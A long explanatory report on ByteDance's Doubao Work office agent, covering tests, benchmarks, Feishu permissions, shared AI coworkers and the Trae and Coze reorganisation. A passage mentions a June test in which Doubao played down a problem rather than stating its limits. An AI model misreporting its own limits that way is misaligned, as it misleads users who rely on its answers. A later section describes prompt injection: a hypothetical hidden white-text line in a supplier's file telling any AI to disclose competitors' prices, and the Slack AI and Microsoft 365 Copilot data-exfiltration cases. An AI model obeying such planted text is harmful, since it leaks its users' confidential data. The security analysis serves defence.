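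In November a column on DoNews gave exact times for several tasks. The columnist used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from another Chinese company, so the results are better evidence about Doubao Work's tools than about ByteDance's models.

| Task | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Animate a rocket launch and the booster's return | About 50 minutes | Nine stages with controls; the catching arms closed too early |
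| Analyse a 110-page half-year report from the liquor company Moutai | 19 minutes | Revenue, profit and cash flow matched the original |
| Write a report on China's liquor market | 13 minutes | Eight listed sources and an explanation of how it estimated market shares |
| Convert that report to Word | 8 minutes | Finished |

In the Moutai analysis, the agent interpreted the figures as well as reporting them. It explained that most of a huge rise in operating cash flow came from the group's finance company, and that cash flow from selling liquor had grown by only 1.9%. After the Moutai work, it also corrected the rocket animation in the same conversation. The conversion to Word looks slow by comparison, since it took more than half as long as producing the report.

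The column is enthusiastic and ends by urging readers to try the product while its offers last. 衣公子 also shared free memberships with readers. Even so, the blogger reported that the start-up's engineers found gaps and small errors when they examined the agent's market research more closely. Their review was a stricter test than a reporter's spot check because the engineers knew the subject and had to act on the advice.

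凤凰周刊 tried the workbenches on household finances, a holiday in Sanya, the furniture in a small flat and a publishing schedule for 2027. From a year's payment records, the agent found 23 coffee purchases totalling 1,106.13 yuan. The magazine's article *把年底杂活丢给豆包工作* (2026) concluded that workbenches make it easier for ordinary people to attempt specialist tasks, but that someone still has to check the results.

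No published benchmark measures Doubao Work as a whole. ByteDance said at launch that Doubao Work was among the first office agents in China to pass two certifications, one for office agents' capabilities and one based on cloud testing, but the announcement gave no scores.

The closest measure is SaaS-Bench, which tests models on 106 business tasks that involve several programs. 郑 cited a score of 1.9% for ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro, meaning it fully completed about two tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 High scored the same, and the best of the 14 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 3.8%. On average, the models passed 29.7% of the individual checkpoints within the tasks.

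The benchmark behind these results is stricter than the hands-on tests, in which the agent finished nearly everything. It counts a task as complete only if every part is right, while reporters accepted slides with a bad logo and a list with one wrong date. Long tasks also have more steps that can go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish a 20-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time, unless it or the user caught errors along the way.

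The benchmark scores are also for models that newer ones have since surpassed, and Doubao Work has offered models from other developers since November 12. The scores do not reflect Doubao Work's own skills and checks, which might improve the results.

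## What the link with Feishu adds: company data, permissions and stored results

Most of the jobs reporters gave Doubao Work at launch used files they supplied or material from the public web. Signing in with a Feishu account lets the agent also use the company's chats, documents, meeting notes and calendars. DoNews reported on launch day that ByteDance presented this as the biggest difference between Doubao Work and other agents.

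### From sign-in to stored result

Signing in ties the agent to one employee's Feishu account. The agent can open a document only if that employee has permission to read it in Feishu and has authorised the agent to use it.

Suppose a manager wants an agenda for a meeting about opening a new shop. With an ordinary chatbot, the manager would have to find the notes from the last meeting, copy the open questions from a group chat and explain who is coming. Doubao Work can take the names from the calendar entry, search the notes for unresolved items and check the chat for anything new.

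ByteDance doesn't explain in its announcement how the agent chooses what to read. It probably searches for a few relevant passages, as most such tools do, because a large company has more messages than a model can read at once. If the search misses an important message, the agent writes the agenda without it.

*字节加入企业办公Agent大战：发布“豆包工作”* (中财网, 2026) points out that Feishu already stores meeting notes and documents automatically, so nobody has to move them for the agent.

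The agent reaches the material through functions, single operations such as opening a document or adding a calendar entry. Feishu offered agents 247 of these in March and 767 by its annual conference on September 15, according to 华商韬略's *上班了！认识下新同事* (2026). Over the same period, the share that ran successfully rose from 78% to 95%. That presumably means only that the operation worked, so the agent may still have opened the wrong document.

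When the agent finishes, it can save the result in Feishu, where colleagues can edit, share and reuse it. The agent can also read it during later tasks. According to Jiemian's report on the conference, *飞书与豆包工作首次协同亮相* (2026), employers keep the knowledge from a project when an employee leaves, and colleagues can reuse a skill that one person has taught the agent.

The stored results can also include mistakes. If a company saves a report with uncorrected errors, like those in the market research for 衣公子's start-up, the agent may later treat the report as company knowledge, and a colleague who checks the source will find an official-looking Feishu document. ByteDance expects the agent's work to improve as the stored material grows, but that depends on people correcting what they save.

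### The same question from two employees

At a company that makes coffee machines, a salesperson and the project manager for a new model might both ask Doubao Work when the machine will ship and whether anything is delaying it.

| Material in Feishu | Salesperson's agent | Project manager's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Company-wide calendar: launch on October 15 | Can read | Can read |
| Sales chat: a customer wants 200 machines in October | Can read | Cannot read |
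| Engineering chat: the pump leaked in two tests | Cannot read | Can read |
| Notes from Tuesday's project meeting: launch moves to November 20 | Cannot read | Can read |
| Draft contract with a second pump supplier, open only to the purchasing team | Cannot read | Cannot read |

The salesperson's agent gives the date as October 15. It mentions the customer's order and reports no sign of a delay. The project manager's agent gives November 20, explains the leaking pump and links to Tuesday's notes. It leaves out the 200 machines, which might be a reason to hurry, and the second supplier, which might make an earlier date possible.

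Both agents use the same model and summarise their material correctly, but the salesperson still gets the wrong date and may promise it to the customer. A careful agent would add that the date comes from a single calendar entry and that the project's own records may be more recent. It could not say much more, because even the existence of a meeting about a delay might be confidential.

The permissions can also stop protecting information once the agent copies it into a new document. If the project manager asks for a written update and shares it with the whole company, everyone can read facts from the restricted chat, because the update has its own sharing settings. Alibaba's DingTalk works similarly. Administrators choose the default permissions for new documents, and a document's owner can change them later, according to DingTalk's help page. A default that suits routine documents may be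 far too open for a summary of the engineering chat.

### Inherited permissions and separate data

ByteDance says the agent inherits Feishu's permissions, so a company does not need to write a second set of access rules. An employee who loses access to a project's files should also lose it in Doubao Work. The AI coworkers that teams share are an exception because they have their own identity and permissions, according to 爱范儿's *入职要老板审批，上班是个e 人，豆包工作 AI 同事让我们离不开了* (2026).

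The agent also follows old permission settings that were made by mistake. Perhaps someone in the coffee-machine company's personnel department saved a salary spreadsheet three years ago with a setting that lets any employee open it. Hardly anyone would have found it by browsing, but an employee who asks Doubao Work what people in similar jobs earn could get the figures within seconds, without the agent breaking any rules.

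Organisations can easily end up with settings like that. DingTalk administrators can allow staff to make documents, and whole knowledge bases, public within the organisation. This is useful for a staff handbook, but people then use it for other things to avoid approving access requests. Microsoft had the same problem with Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, which also follows existing permissions. It published guidance to help customers find overshared files before they introduced Copilot.

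ByteDance also promises to keep personal and company data apart, though its announcement gives no technical details. The promise presumably means that an employee's private Doubao conversations don't end up in the employer's records, and that Feishu documents don't appear in the employee's private chats. This matters because Doubao Work shares a desktop program with China's most popular chatbot.

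Users can still mix work and private material by pasting a work document into a private conversation. The import function that ByteDance added in October could also mix them, because many people's conversations with other AI tools probably cover both work and private life.

Separating two accounts also doesn't keep the data from ByteDance, because its servers have to process a document before the agent can answer a question about it. A company worried about this would need to check the contract and how long ByteDance keeps the text.

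### The controls ByteDance lists

The launch announcement names five security controls without describing them. In business software they usually work as follows.

| Control | What it usually does | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Device access | Lets only approved computers and phones connect | Mistakes by an employee on an approved computer |
| Permission settings | Limit the data and tools an agent can use | Settings that are already too generous |
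| Quotas | Cap how much a person or team can use | Leaks, which may need only one short message |
| Encryption | Makes intercepted or stolen data unreadable | Misuse by an agent that has legitimate access |
| Audit logs | Record what the agent did and for whom | Harm that happens before anyone reads the log |

The logs may be the most useful of these for an office agent, because a manager who finds a wrong figure in a report can see which documents the agent opened. According to Jiemian, managers can see the agents' usage, permissions, costs and records of completed work in one place. Someone still has to check the logs, and a large company's agents could produce far more entries than one person could read.

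Quotas mainly protect the budget. They might also stop an agent stuck repeating the same step all night on a cloud computer.

### The two certifications

At launch, ByteDance cited two certifications, whose names translate roughly as "office agent capability" and "cloud benchmark testing". The announcement doesn't name the organisation that issued them or list the tests.

The most likely issuer is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute that assesses many AI products. ITBear科技资讯 reported in *360联合中国信通院共建企业办公智能体“标尺”* (2026) that CAICT and the security company 360 began drafting a standard for the capabilities of enterprise office agents on July 28. The standard covers a similar subject to ByteDance's first certification, but drafting began only four weeks before Doubao Work came out, so ByteDance may have passed a different CAICT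 test or one from another organisation.

For its CAICT certificate, WPS Comate, a coding assistant from the Chinese software company Kingsoft Office, went through 100 required tests and received an overall result of "pass", according to 中金在线's *中国信通院评估结果出炉* (2026). A pass is evidence that a product can do what the tests cover, but it doesn't show how often the product fails in ordinary use or which of two certified products is better.

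ByteDance's two certifications aren't evidence of security either. Judging by their names, both concern performance, so a company that wants to know whether Doubao Work can resist an attack would need other evidence. CAICT has a separate security assessment for enterprise agents similar to OpenClaw. The first results came out on July 8, and an agent from the AI company Unisound passed, according to 千龙网's *中国信通院首批智能体评估成果发布* (2026).

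### Is company context the main advantage?

By August, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu were all offering other developers' models in their office agents, which made it harder to stand out by having a better model. 龙 cited research by Goldman Sachs, which saw value moving from models to private data, knowledge of a business and specialist expertise. 华商韬略 argued that a general model, however capable, lacks information about how a particular company defines its financial figures or who has the authority to sign for a purchase.

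Only companies that work in Feishu get this advantage, though, and most companies don't use Feishu. 华商韬略 noted that it has fewer users than either DingTalk or WeCom. Companies on those two platforms can use Doubao Work's connectors or upload files themselves, but they don't get the automatic access that ByteDance advertises.

Feishu is much stronger in some industries, such as carmaking. Jiemian reported that about 70% of China's 30 best-selling electric and hybrid car brands use it, as do nine of the ten most valuable listed carmakers. But a carmaker that uses Feishu for every meeting may still keep its engineering drawings and accounts in other systems.

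Feishu 8.0, which ByteDance presented in September, allows outside agents as well as Doubao Work, so a company could connect a competitor's agent to the same documents, much as people connected OpenClaw to Feishu in the spring. ByteDance's remaining advantage is convenience, because Doubao Work is already in Feishu's menu and employees can use it with their existing accounts. That will matter to a small company with no technical staff, but probably less to a carmaker with its own software department.

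Doubao Work also appears to do well with little company context. In October the Chinese testing organisation SuperCLUE compared eight office agents on 13 types of task in document handling, writing and data analysis. Doubao Work came first, according to 中金在线's *SuperCLUE办公AI测评* (2026), which described the competition among the leading products as fierce. A fair comparison requires giving all eight products the same material, so Doubao Work presumably couldn't draw on years of a company's messages. The result suggests that the agent's general skill deserves some of the credit that the launch announcement gives to Feishu.

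A more direct test would be to give Doubao Work the same jobs with and without access to a company's Feishu. ByteDance's announcement included no such comparison.

The quality of companies' stored data is another problem. 郑 cited a Gartner research figure that only 4% of companies have data that AI systems can readily use from one place. Feishu should help with access because it keeps chats, notes and documents together, but it can't identify which of them are still correct.

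At the coffee-machine company, nobody has updated the launch calendar since Tuesday's meeting, so the project manager's agent finds two launch dates and has to choose one. Preferring the newest document is a reasonable rule and works here, but it would fail if an engineer had written a draft this morning with a hopeful date that nobody had approved. Automatic meeting notes make the choice harder because they also record suggestions that people dropped ten minutes later.

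How an agent handles such a conflict matters more than which date it picks. In June, 钛媒体's *给五款国产Agent上了压力测试* (2026) tested how five Chinese agents deal with contradictions and their own limits. The headline contrasted Tencent's WorkBuddy, which stated plainly that it couldn't do something, with Doubao, which played down the problem. The test came two months before Doubao Work, and ByteDance may have improved this since. If it hasn't, a user could receive one date, stated confidently, without learning that there were two.

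Better context may also help individual employees more than it helps the company. Zhu Xiaojing, the head of Walmart China, told Feishu's conference that employees had become more efficient, but that these gains had not made the organisation more efficient because the workflow had not changed. An agent could write the project manager's update in two minutes, but if three executives still have to approve the new launch date, the salesperson will keep promising an October launch until they do.

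### Instructions hidden in files and web pages

A language model receives both the user's request and the documents it reads as text, and it doesn't always distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a command in a file, an email or a web page, a technique called prompt injection.

Suppose the coffee-machine company's purchasing manager asks Doubao Work to compare three suppliers' offers and draft replies. One supplier has added a line to its offer in white text on a white background, asking any AI that reads the file to mention the competitors' prices in its reply. The manager doesn't see the line, but the agent reads it.

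Inherited permissions don't help, because the manager is allowed to read all three offers and the agent has the same rights. Encryption doesn't help either, since the agent has to read the files to compare them. The audit log might show what went wrong, but only after the supplier has received the prices.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, has argued that an agent is most dangerous when it can read private data, read material from strangers and send information out. Doubao Work can do all three when a user connects it to Feishu, lets it browse the web and adds an email connector, and each of these abilities is also a reason to buy it.

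Researchers have found such weaknesses in similar office products. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor showed that a message posted in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI assistant help leak information from private channels. Slack said it had fixed the problem and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

In June 2025 another firm, Aim Security, disclosed a more serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker only needed to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could read the email and pass company data to the attacker, without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers. Both companies blocked a particular method of attack, but it remained difficult for AI assistants to separate instructions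 from other text.

These cases give buyers a reason to ask whether the same attacks would work on Doubao Work, though they aren't evidence that they would. The question matters more because ByteDance's launch announcement doesn't mention hidden instructions. The agent needs permission to operate the computer, which should limit any damage, as should the virtual desktop.

However, one permission can cover many steps, and the agent may come across a hidden instruction long after the user has stopped watching. In the 新浪科技 test, it posted a list of travel plans to a group chat before anyone noticed the wrong date. Asking the user to approve every message that leaves the company would be safer, but a job running overnight on a cloud computer might then stop at its first email and wait until morning.

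## Shared agents with their own staff accounts

When an employee signs in to Doubao Work, the agent uses that person's access to Feishu. An AI coworker, which a team shares, has its own permissions, an entry in the company directory and a manager.

### From Aily to the AI coworker

Feishu answered OpenClaw with Aily, a personal agent released on March 19, 2026, that gave each user a separate assistant. Feishu's head, Xie Xin, hoped everyone would have one within the year, CnTechPost reported. A more advanced version, Aily Pro, could work on several tasks at once. Ren (2026), in *ByteDance's Feishu Updates OpenClaw-Style AI Agent*, listed daily reports, message tracking and data reporting among Aily's jobs. Ren also called the release an update, so Feishu was probably already using the name Aily.

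ByteDance introduced the shared agent, Doubao Work Partner, on September 15 at Feishu's annual conference. Some accounts date the Partner to August, perhaps because Doubao Work itself was released that month. ByteDance gives September 15 as the first release date, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包工作推出“AI同事”* (2026), and 智东西's *飞书8.0全面拥抱Agent，豆包工作伙伴发布，字节持续猛攻企业Agent* (2026) described it as a brand-new product that day. Some companies had shared agents earlier. The dairy company Adopt A Cow had reportedly run its system for four months by early December, so it must have started with a test version or a different product.

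At first only selected customers could try the Partner, as 钛媒体's *飞书发布8.0及团队智能体豆包工作伙伴* (2026) reported. On December 3 ByteDance renamed it the AI coworker and opened it to all of Feishu's enterprise customers, with a 14-day free trial, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026).

ByteDance calls its shared agent China's first team agent with its own identity. Coze 3.0 had already put people and agents into one group chat in June, so the claim to be first depends on the agent having a separate staff account. The closest foreign product is Claude Tag, Anthropic's shared agent for the workplace chat program Slack. APPSO's *豆包工作和飞书，把中国第一个团队Agent拉进了工作群* (2026) cited a podcast in which engineers on Anthropic's Claude Code team estimated that 70–80% of their work went through Claude Tag, though it is their employer's product.

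The head of Walmart China said at the same conference that faster employees don't automatically make a faster company, which is the problem shared agents are meant to solve. GeekPark's *豆包工作 AI 同事发布* (2026) argued that people save time with personal agents but lose most of it asking other teams for information, agreeing on figures and waiting for handovers. Jiemian cited a 2025 McKinsey survey in which only 21% of companies had fundamentally redesigned at least some of their workflows.

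### How a company creates one

An employee can set up an ordinary Feishu bot with a single message. An AI coworker takes longer:

1. An administrator gives the employee the right to create one.
2. The employee opens the AI coworker app in Feishu, gives the agent a name and a picture, and chooses its department and reporting manager.
3. The employee lists the colleagues or departments that can work with it.
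4. An administrator approves it, and the agent appears in the company directory.
5. The team adds it to group chats and opens the documents, tables and business systems it needs.

People who aren't on the list can't find the agent in a search, message it privately or invite it to a meeting. GeekPark compared the procedure to hiring an intern, except that the team has to do the HR paperwork itself. With the extra steps, the company at least knows how many of these agents it has and who asked for each one.

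### Whose access the agent uses

| | Agent signed in as one employee | AI coworker |
|---|---|---|
| Who can assign work | That employee | Any colleague on its list, in a chat, document or meeting |
| What it can read | Material that employee can open and has authorised | Chats it has joined, and material the company has opened to it |
| What it learns | One person's preferences | Rules and methods from the whole team |
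| Who answers for a mistake | Usually the employee who gave it the task | Depends on the company's own rules |

An AI coworker can also start work without being asked. APPSO told its agent to help whenever colleagues asked a certain kind of question, and the agent saved this as a standing instruction. At the September conference, a demonstration agent called Xiaofei found a problem in a project, analysed it and fixed it.

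Separate access keeps information private, but it can also keep an agent from seeing facts its user needs. At the coffee-machine company from the previous section, the salesperson's agent gave the wrong launch date because the salesperson couldn't open the project notes. If the company put one AI coworker into both the sales chat and the engineering chat, the salesperson could get the right date from it but might also learn about the leaking pump.

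GeekPark presented this as an advantage because its staff could get updates from chats they hadn't joined, as long as the agent was a member. This is also a version of what computer scientists call the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little access gets a program with more access to act for them.

Feishu's remedy is a setting that marks a chat as private so the agent doesn't carry its messages into other chats, but someone has to remember to turn it on. In another demonstration reported by 智东西, an agent without the necessary access asked a more senior colleague for permission or an answer, then posted the reply in the group, so the colleague would still need to check who else could read it.

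The clothing brand Teenie Weenie avoids much of the risk by using two agents. Tracy reads the company's main database, finds shops with poor figures and writes a separate recommendation for each. Eliza receives only the recommendations and discusses them with the shop managers. Managers can't get the company's sales figures from Eliza, because Eliza can't open the database. But Eliza has the recommendations for every shop, so one manager might still learn about another's problems.

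### Restocking a shop

钛媒体's *豆包开始卖AI同事* (2026) uses restocking to explain what an AI coworker could do in a business system. In many chains, shops report their stock, regional staff add up the figures and the purchasing department checks supplies, so a delay at any step can leave a shelf empty.

Suppose a clothing shop has 18 white shirts left, sells six a day, and must wait four days for a delivery. The shop manager asks the AI coworker in the group chat whether to order more.

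| Step | What happens | Does a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | The company links the agent to its stock, sales and purchasing systems | Yes, an administrator |
| Check | The agent finds that the shirts will run out in three days, a day before a delivery could arrive | No |
| Draft | It prepares an order for 84 shirts, enough for two weeks, and sends it to the purchasing manager | No |
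| Decide | The purchasing manager accepts, changes or rejects the order | Yes |
| Enter | The agent records the approved order and tells the shop | Covered by the previous approval |
| Follow up | It checks the delivery and reminds the warehouse if it is late | No |

The purchasing manager might know that the shirts were on sale last week and that demand will now fall. The agent could easily miss this, because sales of six a day look the same in the records whether or not the shirts were discounted. 钛媒体 likewise distinguishes an agent's ability to draft a purchase order from the right to approve the purchase.

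According to GeekPark, a person must confirm important actions, such as changing a business system or joining a chat with outsiders. This protects the company only if the person reads what they confirm. At a chain with 77 shops that each need ten products, the purchasing manager would receive 770 drafts. The manager would probably start approving them without looking, unless the company let small orders go through automatically and required approval only for large or unusual ones.

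If the purchasing system has an API, the company can limit the agent to particular operations, such as looking up an order or updating stock. Otherwise the agent uses the system's on-screen interface, as Doubao Work does with other old software. A company can also connect the agent to systems that run only on the internal network.

The company then chooses whose identity the agent uses to log in. If the agent uses the permissions of the employee handling the task, the purchasing system applies that employee's spending limits. A shared service account is simpler to set up, but the purchasing system may record every order under the same name, so an auditor would need the agent's log to find out who asked for the shirts.

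### Who answers for a mistake

上观新闻's *豆包工作向企业开放 “AI同事”，支持团队共用AI、协同开展工作* (2026) reported that companies using ByteDance's product can require the person in charge to confirm important operations. GeekPark wrote that checking, deciding and taking responsibility remain human jobs. This means the agent can't be blamed, but it doesn't settle which person is responsible.

If the shop receives 840 shirts instead of 84, several people could share responsibility. The purchasing manager is the obvious one, having approved the order, but the shop manager asked for it, another colleague may have taught the agent the wrong restocking rule, and the agent has its own reporting manager. Responsibility is easier to assign with a personal agent, because the same employee usually gives it the task, supplies the material and checks the result.

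Customers and suppliers will hold the company responsible, since software isn't a legal person even if it's listed in the staff directory. Inside the company, a workable rule would be that whoever confirms an action is responsible for it, and the reporting manager is responsible for everything the agent does without confirmation. That would give the manager a good reason to limit what the agent can do alone.

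Shared memory makes mistakes harder to trace. When one employee corrects the agent, it can apply the correction to everyone's work, even if the correction is wrong. Companies can view and edit the agent's memory, but someone first has to suspect that a bad rule is causing the errors.

### APPSO's trial

APPSO, a publication of the technology site 爱范儿, tested the shared agent, called the Partner, through early access in September. It added the agent to its newsroom's chats and named it "Ai Jun".

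The agent's first job was to find AI news every morning, judge whether each story was worth covering, and use the editors' feedback to improve its choices. When someone shared a link to an X post in the chat, the agent read the post, assessed it and added it to the list of story ideas.

The more demanding job was programming. The newsroom had a plug-in for laying out articles on WeChat, and staff used the chat to suggest improvements to it. When one person asked to download articles in Markdown, a simple text format, the agent recorded the request as a lower-priority new feature. After APPSO told it to go ahead, the agent unpacked the plug-in, changed the code and returned a new version in under ten minutes.

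That version had bugs, which colleagues had to discover by using it. They could report them in the same chat without explaining the project again. The agent asked for screenshots and screen recordings, examined its code and fixed the bugs. This is the only failure APPSO described in detail.

In the second stage, APPSO made the agent a permanent project coordinator, assigned it a manager to report to, and added it to the editorial, video and project chats. If a story needed a video, the agent could ask the video team for filming and editing dates and pass them to the editor. Staff could tell it to change a deadline or the person responsible in the newsroom's Feishu table. It also built a dashboard to track the progress of stories.

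The agent was especially useful in meetings. Often the person who knew most about a project was absent, and everyone else had to search old messages. The agent could now check the table and the chats while people moved on to the next subject, and contact colleagues if information was missing. The meeting's owner must first turn on AI summaries and allow agents to join.

Different editors taught the agent APPSO's style and the publication's rules for reporting model names, prices and test scores. APPSO also connected the agent to a tool for publishing on the internal network, so anyone in the chat could ask for a web page made from the newsroom's data.

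The article's headline says the staff can no longer do without the agent, but the article doesn't count wrong answers or missed deadlines, or compare how long stories took before and after. The trial is therefore better evidence of what the agent can do than of how reliably it does it. Testing an agent in a newsroom is also relatively low-risk, because editors check most things before publication.

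GeekPark published its findings after using its own AI coworker for less than a week. The agent wrote the department's weekly report and listed the unfinished jobs for an event whose details were scattered across several chats. Its activity record showed that it had also consulted the related documents and tables, without anyone granting it extra access for the task.

### What customers report

The customer cases involve larger systems and have more numbers.

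| Company | Work the agent does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt A Cow (dairy products) | Calculates milk shortages and surpluses | 4 hours a day reduced to 30 minutes |
| Hengan (hygiene products) | Traces returned goods and reminds the people responsible | Response time cut from about 3 minutes to 30 seconds |
| Mengshi (off-road vehicles) | Checks suppliers' test data for new parts | Problems reach an engineer within 30 minutes, instead of half a day |
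| IM Motors (electric cars) | Prepares and follows up joint reviews with a self-driving partner | Preparation per agenda item cut from 30 minutes to 5; about 30% less rework |

Adopt A Cow divides its supply chain among four agents, which handle milk supply, production, shipping between warehouses and customer orders. When someone mentions in the chat that a production line has broken down, the agents record the fault, calculate how many bottles will be missing and which provinces will be affected, and send a plan to the person in charge, which they carry out once that person agrees. GeekPark reported that the system also warns of shortages or surpluses 48 hours earlier and enters 78% of repetitive orders.

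Hengan's agent follows explicit rules. If a returned product has reached the warehouse but customer service hasn't created a return order, the agent reminds customer service. If the order exists but the warehouse hasn't recorded the product, it reminds the warehouse. It escalates cases more than three days old and passes complicated ones to people. Hengan went from a pilot to national use in 11 days, covering 13 warehouses and 64 service providers.

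Hengan's agent handles more than 1,000 enquiries and reminders a day. If an employee used to spend the full three minutes working on each, the agent would save about 42 hours of work a day, or five full-time jobs. If most of the three minutes was waiting, it would save much less labour.

Mengshi expects to save more than 1,000 hours a year across 40 engineers, which is only about half an hour per engineer each week. The faster warnings may be worth more, because an engineer who hears about a faulty part in the morning can contact the supplier the same day.

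APPSO attributes the Adopt A Cow and Hengan figures to the customers, and 钛媒体 describes IM Motors' results as company disclosures. ByteDance has an interest in publicising customers that did well, so launch-week articles are unlikely to include customers whose agents performed badly.

The figures compare the agents with the manual work they replaced, but not with cheaper software. APPSO noted that much of this work had clear rules and took time mainly because employees had to move between systems. An ordinary program might do Adopt A Cow's milk calculation just as quickly. The agent's advantage is probably that it can understand an informal message about a broken production line, and measuring that would require giving the same messages to the agent and an ordinary program.

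The published results also omit error rates. The 48-hour warnings are valuable if most are correct, but a false alarm could make Adopt A Cow move milk to the wrong province. The results don't subtract the time people spend checking the agents' plans or the cost of running the agents.

ByteDance says more than 1,000 companies have connected to the service. Its named customers include the drinks company Genki Forest, the instant-noodle maker Master Kong and Bosch China, whose development team uses an AI coworker to collect fault reports from different chats. GeekPark says the 1,000 companies took part in the trial, so the total doesn't show how many use an agent every day or have decided to pay for one. It presumably also counts each company equally, regardless of how much it uses the service.

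## What became of Trae and Coze

In October, within ten weeks of Trae and Coze joining Doubao, ByteDance put Trae's office agent and code editor into one application, closed the separate office app, and set an end date for the plans Coze sold to companies. In August, ByteDance had planned to combine Trae Work and Coze with Doubao's office functions and keep the code editor as its own product line.

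### One Trae application with two modes

Until October, Trae Work was for documents, data and other office tasks, and Trae Code was for software development. On October 9, ByteDance merged the two programs into one application called Trae, for computers, phones and the web.

In the code-editor mode, a programmer opens one project, edits the code and looks for bugs. In the agent mode, the user describes the result they want and can run several agents on different projects at once, according to 凤凰网's *字节TraeWork与TraeCode合并，打造全链路开发平台* (2026). All finished work, including code changes, slides and videos, appears in one list.

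According to a DoNews column, Trae's product introduction explained the merger using the example of an event registration website. Before anyone writes code, someone has to settle the registration rules, decide what each page contains and work out what happens to submitted forms. With both modes in one application, the agent that builds the site can use the document that sets out the rules without anyone moving it between programs.

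Trae Code users received the new version automatically, while Trae Work users saw a prompt to install it and transfer their data. The transfer included chats, account data and credits, as well as data stored on the user's computer, according to TechNode. ByteDance still described the new version as a test and released it in batches.

The separate Trae Work service was due to close on October 23, two weeks after the announcement. Releasebot's *TRAE Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the product's update log, dates a one-click migration tool to October 15, eight days before the planned closure. The tool finds the old program, shows the progress of the transfer, retries if it fails and offers to uninstall Trae Work afterwards. Daily users had enough time to migrate, but occasional users could easily have missed the deadline.

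### What programmers complained about

After the update, one programmer found that Trae opened in agent mode and had to switch modes and select the project again to get back to writing code. There was no clear setting for the starting mode, and closing the window left an icon in the system tray. The programmer asked on Trae's official forum for an option for people who only want the code editor.

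It isn't clear whether ByteDance answered. The updates of October 15 and 20 let users choose which key sends a message and fixed several layout problems, but the log lists no setting for the starting mode. The second update also made the agent button in the title bar green to make it easier to notice.

One forum post is not enough to tell how many people were annoyed, but an extra step at every launch affects Trae's regular users most. About 6,000 people wrote code with it on more than 200 days in 2025, out of 1.6 million monthly users at the end of that year.

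### Did the new Trae follow the August plan?

ByteDance kept Trae's code editor, as it had said it would. But in October it moved Trae Work into the code editor's application rather than into Doubao. Trae and Doubao Work can both make slides and web pages, plan long tasks and run several agents together. A DoNews columnist asked why Trae needed to duplicate what Doubao Work could already do.

ByteDance arguably kept to the plan. It never promised to remove office functions from Trae, and Trae's team had reportedly already contributed to Doubao Work's computer control. People leaving Trae Work could also choose between the new Trae and Doubao Work, which added an import function on October 14. Doubao Work did not import credits, so anyone with a large balance had a reason to choose the new Trae.

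That arrangement is reasonable for programmers, whose work includes plenty of documents. But other office workers still have to figure out which ByteDance agent is meant for them.

Trae may also have lost its leader in the six weeks before the merger. DoNews relayed a social media post that cited insiders as saying Shi Yang, Trae's former head, had left before the October holiday. Shi was reportedly starting an office AI company with Fu Yue, ByteDance's former head of AI data and security, and investors had reportedly valued it at about $200 million. The company would compete in the market that ByteDance assigned to Doubao Work.

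### Coze stops selling to companies

Coze kept its own name after August. The product history in 中华网's *字节AI开发平台“扣子”企业版下架* (2026) lists no version after Coze 3.0, which came out before the merger. The next large change came with a notice on October 29 that ByteDance would withdraw the enterprise edition in stages.

| Plans | Sales | End of service |
|---|---|---|
| Older advanced personal, team and enterprise plans bought through Volcano Engine | ByteDance had already replaced them | December 31, 2026, with automatic refunds for unused time |
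| Current standard and flagship enterprise plans | No new customers from November 30, 2026 | December 31, 2027, including any renewals and added seats |

Only the older Coze plans in the table are closing, so an agent built on an ordinary account should keep working. One of those plans is for individuals, so the closure affects them as well as companies. Some headlines, including that of Southern Metropolis Daily's *字节AI应用“扣子”将全面下线* (2026), announced the end of all of Coze, but that article describes only those plans.

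Coze's builders had already lost one way to reach the public. Doubao removed user-made agents on July 15, the day new Chinese rules on humanlike AI services took effect. 凤凰网's *一年卖了5000万，第一批明星AI产品还是下线了* (2026) linked the removal to the rules' restrictions on emotional dependence, which were so vague that the large platforms preferred to drop the feature. Tencent and Alibaba also dropped it around that time, so the merger is unlikely to have caused Doubao's removal.

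The enterprise notice surprised people because ByteDance had been expanding that edition only three months earlier. In July it raised the price of the standard plan from 498 to 980 yuan a month, increased the number of seats from two to five, and added project spaces and tools that let several agents work together. The price per seat fell from 249 to 196 yuan, but a company with two users had to pay almost twice as much.

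### What happens to a company's workflows

A Coze customer may have spent months building workflows. The steps of a workflow that produces a morning news brief, for example, are easy to write down, but it is difficult to move its connections, such as the password for a paid news service, the permission to post in the staff chat, and any other program that calls the workflow through an API.

ByteDance said it would explain later how customers could export and back up their conversations, memory, files, coding projects and workflows. It also said it was planning other products for companies but didn't name them. National Business Daily reported on November 4 that ByteDance had described the halt in sales as a pause while it reorganised its enterprise services. On November 9, DoNews noted that customers still didn't know whether they could move their workflows or keep using their existing interfaces.

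Doubao Work is the obvious destination for Coze users, and it would probably be simpler for a task like preparing a news brief. But a company that needs the same checks in the same order every day, for example to approve invoices, would lose Coze's fixed steps.

Companies with their own engineers have another option. ByteDance released Coze's development platform and its tools for running agents as open-source software in July 2025, so these companies can install them on their own servers. They would then have to pay for the servers and maintenance, and avoiding those costs was much of the reason to subscribe.

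Tencent's closure of Yuanqi, a similar agent builder, gives an idea of the work involved. Tencent sent customers to its platform for businesses, where they had to rewrite prompts, set up custom tools again and reconnect their WeChat accounts. The automatic replies people had built for those accounts stopped when Yuanqi closed on November 9, but Tencent gave them two more months to export their data.

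### Why ByteDance withdrew the market leader

Coze led its market in 2025, but the market was tiny. IDC estimated that Chinese companies spent about 250 million yuan on cloud platforms for building agents that year, and that Coze received 19.3% of it, or about 48 million yuan. That is less than 2% of Feishu's annual recurring revenue. The estimate excludes what customers paid for using the models, so Coze may have brought ByteDance more. ByteDance hasn't published the enterprise edition's revenue, costs or renewal rate.

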